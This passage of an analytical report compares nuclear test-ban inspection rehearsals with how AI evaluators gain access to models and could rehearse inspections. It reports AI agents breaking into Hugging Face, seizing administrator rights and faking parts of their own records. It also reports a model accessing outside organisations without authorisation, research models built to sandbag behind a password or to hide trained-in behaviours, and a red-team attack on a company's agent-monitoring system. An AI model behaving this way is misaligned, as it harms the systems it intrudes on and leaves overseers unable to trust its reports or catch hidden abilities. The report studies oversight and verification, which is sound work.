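A state thinking of cheating would consider every step needed to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success: other states locate the event well enough, the Council approves an inspection, the inspectors get adequate access, and they reach the right finding. If these chances are independent, all four steps succeed only 41 per cent of the time. That might still deter a government with a lot to lose. But the exercises mostly bear on the last step, and improving its chance from 80 to 95 per cent would raise the overall chance only to 49 per cent.

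Robinson concentrated on the earlier links. He objected that the United States would need the Council's permission to inspect anyone, and that its own vote would count for less than 2 per cent. He was right on both points, as the United States would have one vote in 51, or 1.96 per cent. He went too far in saying that "nothing has yet been decided" about how to respond to a violation, because the treaty lists several possible responses. But none of them is automatic, so a state that cheated could reasonably hope that the others would fail to agree.

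The American committee also doubted that an inspection would tell the United States much. It thought that if the country ever had enough evidence to request one, it would probably already know whether a nuclear explosion had taken place. But that evidence might be secret, and the National Research Council noted that secrecy can limit the diplomatic use of American intelligence. Inspectors from many countries could give other governments facts they could examine for themselves, which may be very useful even if the United States learns nothing new.

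If the exercises were meant to win over the countries that keep the treaty from entering into force, they have had little apparent success. After the Kazakhstan exercise, Tibor Tóth told Arms Control Today he hoped that the nine countries whose ratification was still needed would join "one by one". Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, so the number is nine again.

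### Rehearsals with and without a mandate

Robinson's own career provides a more encouraging example. In the late 1980s, he was the chief American negotiator on two older treaties with the Soviet Union, which limited the size of nuclear explosions and had waited more than a decade for ratification. The two governments agreed on joint experiments to "try before buy", as he put it, and in 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Senate later approved the treaties unanimously. Robinson credits the strong verification and both sides' familiarity with it. The end of the Cold War must have helped too, but unlike the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, this rehearsal involved real nuclear explosions and rival governments with real secrets.

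| | Legal basis at the time | What the players worked with | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban field exercises | Treaty not in force | Fictional states, partly invented evidence | No inspection is possible yet |
| American–Soviet experiments, 1988 | Two treaties signed but not ratified | Real nuclear explosions | Both treaties entered into force |
| UK–Norway trials | No treaty on dismantling warheads | Fictional states, a mock weapon | No such treaty yet |
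| Chemical challenge inspections | Convention in force since 1997 | Real states, a hypothetical accusation | No known request for a real one |

The United Kingdom and Norway began working together in 2007 on how inspectors might confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. No treaty required it, and none does today. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians, who have no nuclear weapons, played a fictional nuclear-armed state, and the British, who do have them, played inspectors from a country without any. They used a radioactive stand-in for the warhead. The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a pass or a fail, so inspectors can learn whether the object inside matches its owner's declaration without learning how the object works.

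Having no mandate made some of this easier. The United Kingdom and Norway could choose one narrow problem, swap roles and try out methods that either might later reject, and neither had to fear an accusation at the end. They still had real secrets to protect, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom to help Norway acquire a nuclear weapon. Their work is evidence that engineers can design such an inspection, but because both countries are friendly NATO members, it shows very little about whether Russia or China would accept one.

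Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member already has the right to request a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. The rules also favour the accuser more than those of the test-ban treaty do. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so abstentions count in favour of inspection.

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has rehearsed this too. In a 2011 exercise, Australia requested an inspection of Thailand over an invented accusation (OPCW, 2011). The staff had known for some time when the fieldwork would take place, but not when the request would reach headquarters. The test-ban Commission could copy that surprise launch, but a realistic test would also require its staff to pack and ship the cargo. The convention's members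 also made readiness a standing obligation when their first review conference asked the staff to maintain "a high standard of readiness" and report any problems. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) shows that the staff were still reporting almost two decades later.

Yet no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and there is no sign of a request since. Even the United States, which repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years, never asked for one. After the 2018 attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, Jonathan Greengarden, a law student, argued for inspecting Syria in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). In the subtitle, he describes such a request as "uncharted territory".

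Entry into force may not by itself bring inspections under the test-ban treaty. States have had a stronger right to request inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, with an easier vote and a trained inspectorate, and have never used it. They may fear finding nothing, provoking a counter-accusation or exposing their intelligence sources. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, though nobody could observe this. It did not deter the attack on Douma in Syria, which had joined the convention five years earlier.

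A mandate for routine inspections gives inspectors practice that no rehearsal can match. OPCW inspectors regularly visit declared chemical sites, where real hosts have a legal duty to admit them and commercial secrets to protect. The test-ban treaty provides for no routine inspections, so even after it enters into force, its inspectors would have to keep learning mainly from exercises until a state asked for the first real inspection and 30 others agreed.

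## What access do AI evaluators have today, and who can compel it?

Unlike test-ban inspectors, who have yet to carry out a real inspection, AI evaluators already work on real systems. These evaluators are government institutes and independent organisations that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and a few have desks inside the companies that build them. They nearly always have access because the company agreed to it. The main exception is in the European Union, where the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. By early December it had apparently only asked questions. No international agreement gives anyone the right to inspect an AI system.

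### From a customer's account to a desk in the building

Evaluators need no special permission to test a model that is already on the market. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 15 of its evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, and date from the first half of 2025. Testing a released model is the nearest thing in AI to monitoring from afar, because a company can't easily prevent it. But evaluators see only what a customer sees, which excludes unreleased models and whatever the company does with them internally.

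Evaluators can test a model before release only if the company provides it. METR published summaries of such tests for two American companies' models in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to its *Updates*. Governments have also depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that by May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. Among European authorities, only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

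Companies also put filters around their models to block dangerous requests. A test run through those filters may show how well they work, but not what the model could do without them. During an investigation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block hacking requests. METR used this version to analyse evidence and did not test it, but the case shows that a company can switch off filters for outsiders.

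There appears to be no public example from 2026 of a company giving outside evaluators the weights of a leading closed model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy could run the model without the company. Training records are almost as hard to get. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to know how models were trained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it withholds details of the models' architecture.

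Evaluators working inside a company can see things that no test of the finished model would show. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. METR also assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It thanked the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier arrangements had allowed. A second round of assessments ran from August to October.

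### Institutes that practise together

Governments have rehearsed AI testing jointly through a group founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science around the time of a San Diego meeting at which Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The British institute, UK AISI (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

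The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and no single institute is likely to have native speakers of all the languages that matter.

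The third exercise, published in July 2025, appears to be the latest. It tested agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI names participants from all ten members except the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

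The main product of these exercises is a shared method. UK AISI describes the goal of the third exercise as building common best practices for testing agents, and the network issued a best-practice document in 2026. This is a sensible place to start because testers can get different results from the same agent by giving it different tools, instructions or time limits, and governments would then argue about the test instead of discussing the agent.

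In test-ban terms, this resembles a directed exercise more than a full simulation. Nobody has to play a company with something to hide, negotiate access to a closed room or work out what happened from incomplete evidence. The institutes also test with permission in their ordinary work, so they have had little reason to practise dealing with an unwilling party. Their exercises can make results easier to compare, but provide no evidence about how the institutes would cope with obstruction.

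### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. Their investigation is the closest thing so far to an inspection after a suspicious event. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

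OpenAI set the limits. It chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such cases in a post the day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several things an outsider might most want to know:

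- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were any good

In a test-ban inspection, by contrast, the inspected state would have no say in which questions the team asked.

The investigators first arrived on the evening of 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, and planned to stay for two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this selection in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. It eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised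 message board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. This check is one of the strongest parts of the investigation, because they didn't have to take OpenAI's word that it had handed over enough. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both.

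The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, and had to request each set of data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

The agents may have damaged the evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, they had obtained administrator rights on the computers running the software behind it. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. The investigators also found that agents had faked part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. Unlike a nuclear explosion, AI agents can alter the evidence they leave behind, so an investigator has to consider that both the company and the agents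 may have changed it, and that a delay gives both more time to do so.

The volume of material created another weakness. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied this model, and some of the agents under investigation had also run on it. This is similar to Arcania lending Wang Jun his radiation detectors. The investigators checked what they could, found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and expect that others remain.

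### Who edits the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought important information was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

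METR took no payment, but used free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000 for the analysis. Its investigators also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced their judgement while they edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that needing a company's consent can affect an investigation even when no one suppresses a finding.

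Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. One, commenting on the copy posted to the online forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested making it compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents.

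What METR got at OpenAI also fell short of its own standard. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks that could take weeks or months. Six days were enough to establish in detail what many of the agents had done, but the agreed questions did not cover why training had produced agents that would do it.

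### The promises of September

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside each company over a longer period. At the end of the month, leaders of both companies and other major developers signed an accord at the White House committing their companies to use independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary, so the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and make public.

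On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees already had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons from Anthropic's August risk report.

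OpenAI set tighter terms during the summer. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August, partly overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. They could see internal code and documents, but were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

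The arrangements differ most in what evaluators may publish:

| Arrangement in 2026 | What evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, review of its monitoring system | A broad summary, which OpenAI may redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | A detailed report, which OpenAI may redact. The evaluators may say whether important information is missing |
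| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | Findings without prior approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Much the same as the second tier, with far more access |

The right to challenge a redaction publicly is valuable because readers then know that something is missing and whether the evaluators think it should be, though they still can't judge the redaction for themselves. Redactions are also likely to remove important information because, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, what a company regards as a trade secret can be what an evaluator needs to assess a risk.

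Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them home. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. Another problem is that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

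The companies also have reason to be careful, because they worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and anyone who holds such secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Managed access in the test-ban treaty addresses the same conflict between access and secrecy, but a state that limits access must offer another way to show that it has complied. None of the companies' published promises seems to include such a duty.

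### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access instead of bargaining for it. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to matter across the Union, in particular after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. According to the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the AI Office must first consult the Board, where the member states sit, but an evaluation does not need approval by vote, as a test-ban inspection does.

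The Commission may appoint independent experts for an evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, which lets other software query it, or by further technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards (European Commission's *Article 92*). The law firm CMS noted that the draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. The final rules on the technical means of access took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

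If a company refuses an inspection, the Commission can restrict its model's access to the European market and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine can't force a company to let inspectors in, but it can make refusal expensive. The test-ban treaty sets no such fine for obstruction.

So far the Commission has started with the least intrusive of these powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies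 that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urging the EU to escalate to evaluations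 and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

There are two reasons not to treat the Commission's powers as proven. First, Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents at all. This may well be because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing and mainly involved an unreleased model, whereas the Act chiefly concerns models on the European market. If the Act doesn't cover such incidents, the Commission's powers are weakest where an inspection would be most useful. Second, the AI Office has not publicly carried out an evaluation against a company's wishes. It has some technical practice from the network's cybersecurity tests, but in those tests no company's lawyers contested each request.

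The United States has fewer legal means to compel access. An Illinois law will require audits, but not until 2028. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and can demand documents, has opened an industry-wide probe into AI developers. The probe may reveal internal records, but that is different from testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

### No treaty to inspect under

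European law applies to American companies because they sell in Europe. It has much less force against a developer that sells nothing there, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Those exempt systems are probably the ones that rival governments would most want to inspect.

An international agreement could fill that gap, but none exists. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November, and Virkkunen said it was raising the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the signatories of the open letter want the EU to support. A government that suspects another of building a dangerous AI system has no body to send a request for an inspection to, and nobody has agreed what evidence such a request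 would need.

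## Could AI evaluators rehearse an intrusive inspection in the same way?

AI evaluators could rehearse most of an intrusive inspection, but they would have to invent the agreement as well as the suspected violator. The scriptwriters for the exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia made up the countries but worked from a real treaty, which defines the violation, the right to ask for an inspection and the time limits. AI has no such treaty, so a mock inspection would test draft rules as much as the people applying them. AI exercises would have advantages, though, because the organisers could actually commit the violation on a small scale and run parts of the search hundreds of times.

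### Writing the rules first

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an imaginary agreement that would suit an exercise script. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run, the long calculation that produces a model, above a set amount of computation. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Inspectors could then check whether there had been an undeclared run above the limit. Because that question has a yes-or-no answer, it makes a better first scenario than whether a country's AI is dangerous.

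The inspection also needs a trigger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests several, including a computing pattern that does not match the declared work, a credible third-party report and a missed declaration. A mismatch would be a trigger much like the tremor in Arcania, since it might have an innocent explanation.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that some inspections should be triggered automatically, because states tend not to request an inspection of a country that a great power protects. The absence of requests for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention fits that argument. With an automatic trigger, the planners of an exercise would also not need to invent a vote on whether to inspect.

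The planners would then have to choose who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found that the sides in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, while treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors about half the time. An American–Chinese exercise might therefore swap roles, as the players did at Snezhinsk, and a wider one might use a neutral team. Either way, good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. A permanent inspectorate would have to retain such people, whereas an exercise could borrow them for a few weeks.

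A company or research institute would need to lend a working data centre, and some of its staff could play the host. They would know the site and have real trade secrets to protect, which might make them more reluctant than the people who played Arcania to let the inspectors try anything awkward.

### Twenty-nine days to the limit

Suppose the agreement forbids undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The suspected data centre has 100,000 AI chips. Each can carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice:

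100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Under the test-ban treaty's timetable, the first measurements may start as late as nine days after the request. To catch this run in progress, a rival would have to notice it and request an inspection within about 20 days of its start. If the request came later, the inspectors would find a finished model. Daley warns that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model.

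Latecomers would still have evidence to examine:

| Evidence | What it could show | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power records | The site was busy for a month | Blame ordinary customers, or run other work alongside |
| Logs | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | Delete or forge entries, or withhold code and data as trade secrets |
| Chips | Whether the declared number is there, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Keep more chips at an undeclared site |
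| Stored weights | An undeclared model exists | Copy the file elsewhere and erase it |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to tell from power records what a determined government's chips are doing. They think temporary access to the code would help.

A model's weights don't record how much computing went into them. They are also easy to move, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Radioactive xenon decays at a rate no government can change, but digital evidence can last for years or disappear in an afternoon.

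Counting chips is the most old-fashioned of these checks and probably the easiest to rehearse. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips and look for tampering. They could compare the count with production records, since a single company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But even a correct count would not show how the chips had been used.

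Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for this purpose. The host keeps a register of all the work its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the host then argues that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. The 29 days in the example are 7.9 per cent of a year, so the host would have to account for more than 92 per cent of its chip time over a year.

Present tools may not be accurate enough. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. If the estimate were consistently 10 per cent too low, a year's records could miss more than 36 days of work, about a week more than the forbidden run would need. Over one month, the same error would hide only three days' work. Frequent checks would therefore help, provided that inspectors also kept track of the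 total.

Inspectors could also re-run some of the registered work to see whether they get the same result. Suppose they divide the year's work into equal pieces, each the output of 1,000 chips for one day. That makes 36,500 pieces. If the host has forged 7.9 per cent of them to cover the run, and a re-run always exposes a forgery, the chance of missing every forged piece in n random checks is:

(1 − 0.079)ⁿ

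This falls below 5 per cent at 37 checks, or about a thousandth of the year's work. Random choice stops a state from confining its cheating to items it knows inspectors will skip, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out. But both sides would have to trust the computers that do the re-running, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A clever forgery might also pass a re-run.

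### What inspectors could use now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six fairly independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems, but the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

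A first exercise would therefore be rather low-tech, with inspectors counting chips, reading registers and questioning engineers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, which is a good reason to practise arguing about access early.

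The script should also include a violation at a site other than the one being inspected. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what a known data centre did from making sure that no hidden one exists. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared sites a critical challenge for AI agreements. If the forbidden run took place at an undeclared site, inspectors could correctly clear the declared data centre even though the country had broken the agreement. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, but a team inspecting one data centre can't do either.

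### Rooms that stay locked

A host would want to withhold its models, training data, customers' files and any military work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, favours structured transparency. Under this approach, the two sides agree on a few narrow claims, such as "these chips only answered users' requests", and outsiders check them without seeing the weights or the data. This resembles the British–Norwegian information barrier, which showed only whether a sealed object passed or failed.

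The test-ban treaty limits closed areas to 5 per cent of a full-sized inspection area, and a similar limit might work better for chips than for land. If a host closed off 5 per cent of the chips in the example, those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could tolerate a locked room holding that many chips if they visited often enough.

However, 20 such rooms in different data centres would again contain 100,000 chips, and improved methods increasingly let separate sites train a single model together. The rules would therefore need to limit the total number of closed chips across the country. Inspectors could also restrict the data flowing in and out of each room. Scher and Thiergart think this could make joint training inefficient while still letting the chips answer users, without requiring anyone to see the code.

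Planners could write different rules on refusal and rehearse the same dispute under each. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Under the test-ban treaty's rules, Wang Jun could only threaten to leave. If a refusal had counted as a violation, he would have had more leverage, but Arcania would have had to either risk exposing unrelated secrets or be found in violation. One exercise could show which rule gives inspectors enough leverage to do their job, though not which rule governments would accept.

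### Guilty and innocent models

An agreement might instead require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. A developer could then cheat by training its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a rehearsal by Britain's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The three organisations took the idea from a blind auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, and added models that were not sandbagging but could mislead the investigators.

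A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task unless the prompt included a secret password. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and a small change in the formatting of the instructions restored its full ability. The password and the formatting change let the organisers establish the ground truth by showing that each model had ability it was not using.

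The other three models were innocent, but the red team gave two of them odd habits. One used too many double negatives, and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. These habits served the same purpose as Walker's red herrings in Kazakhstan.

A second team, the blue team, had to work out which models were guilty without knowing how they were made. A referee enforced the rules and judged the result. The organisers set numerical thresholds for a clear win before the game began. The blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each guilty model was guilty and at most 50 per cent confident that any innocent one was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow.

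After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and recommended Cedar, one of the two guilty ones, as the only model fit for release. The organisers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and allowed it to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored Cedar's hidden abilities, which revealed its guilt. The team also cleared an innocent model, but it lost confidence in its correct accusation against Oak and finished with two right out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

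The most useful finding is that the method that exposed Cedar requires permission to train the model, so an inspector with only a customer's account could not have used it. The team also ran short of time, and later analysis suggested that the same method would probably have caught Oak on the hacking exercises. Organisers of a mock inspection could give several teams different levels of access to the same model and compare what each team misses.

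Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees. They also trained the guilty models to hide their abilities. This imitates a dishonest developer reasonably well, but a model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it might be easier or harder to catch.

### Eleven thousand searches

Inspections are much easier to repeat when software does the investigating. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 searches in total. At the end of each search, the agent could make ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any of them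 was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of searches using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 per cent. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Each figure comes from 896 searches, so if the searches were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The Commission cannot measure an instrument's value this way, because it cannot repeat the search in Jordan hundreds of times without the gravity meter.

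Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent neglected the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. The inspectors in Jordan had a similar problem when they analysed data too late for it to help them decide where to look next.

The results are less reliable than they might seem from the total of 11,648 searches. Repeating a search on one model shows how reliable the agent is against that model, but the experiment covered only 14 kinds of behaviour, and an inspector might face a different one. Allowing ten guesses was also generous. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure false accusations, which were the blue team's main failing in the sandbagging game.

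The way the organisers planted the behaviour mattered even more. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool found it more than 80 per cent of the time. The tool helped much less with models that had learned by imitating conversations. Planners of a mock inspection would face the same problem as the designers in Jordan, who used cobalt in place of iodine. A substitute can make the search easier or harder than it would be for the real thing.

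Human teams could still build up a useful record. The final sandbagging game took the blue team 240 person-hours. Supporting a claim of 90 per cent reliability would require 29 straight successes. Playing 29 games of that length would take four people working 40 hours a week about 44 weeks, not counting the time to make the models. But these games rehearse only the examination of a model that someone has already handed over. Organisers would still need an occasional full exercise to test whether inspectors could obtain the right model.

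### The nearest attempts so far

Lucid's project is probably the closest anyone has come to a mock AI inspection. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with eight AI chips each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment is meant to check where the computing happens, how the host uses the chips and which model is loaded. The institute's own experts then play the part of a cheating host, trying to fake the chips' identity, falsify power readings and send data out by hidden routes.

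The test's best feature is its independence. The institute writes the test plan, Lucid does not see it in advance, and the two agree beforehand to publish the results even if they are bad. The test-ban exercises have no such promise to publish. However, Lucid's account includes no results yet, and the company says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips.

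Such a small cluster could still host a proper scenario. Sixteen chips of the kind in the earlier example would carry out 10²² operations in about 18 days. If the planners made the limit 10,000 times smaller, the control team could secretly decide whether to break it, then send in inspectors who had not been told. The power use, logs and weights would then be real and consistent with one another, unlike the mixed evidence in Kazakhstan.

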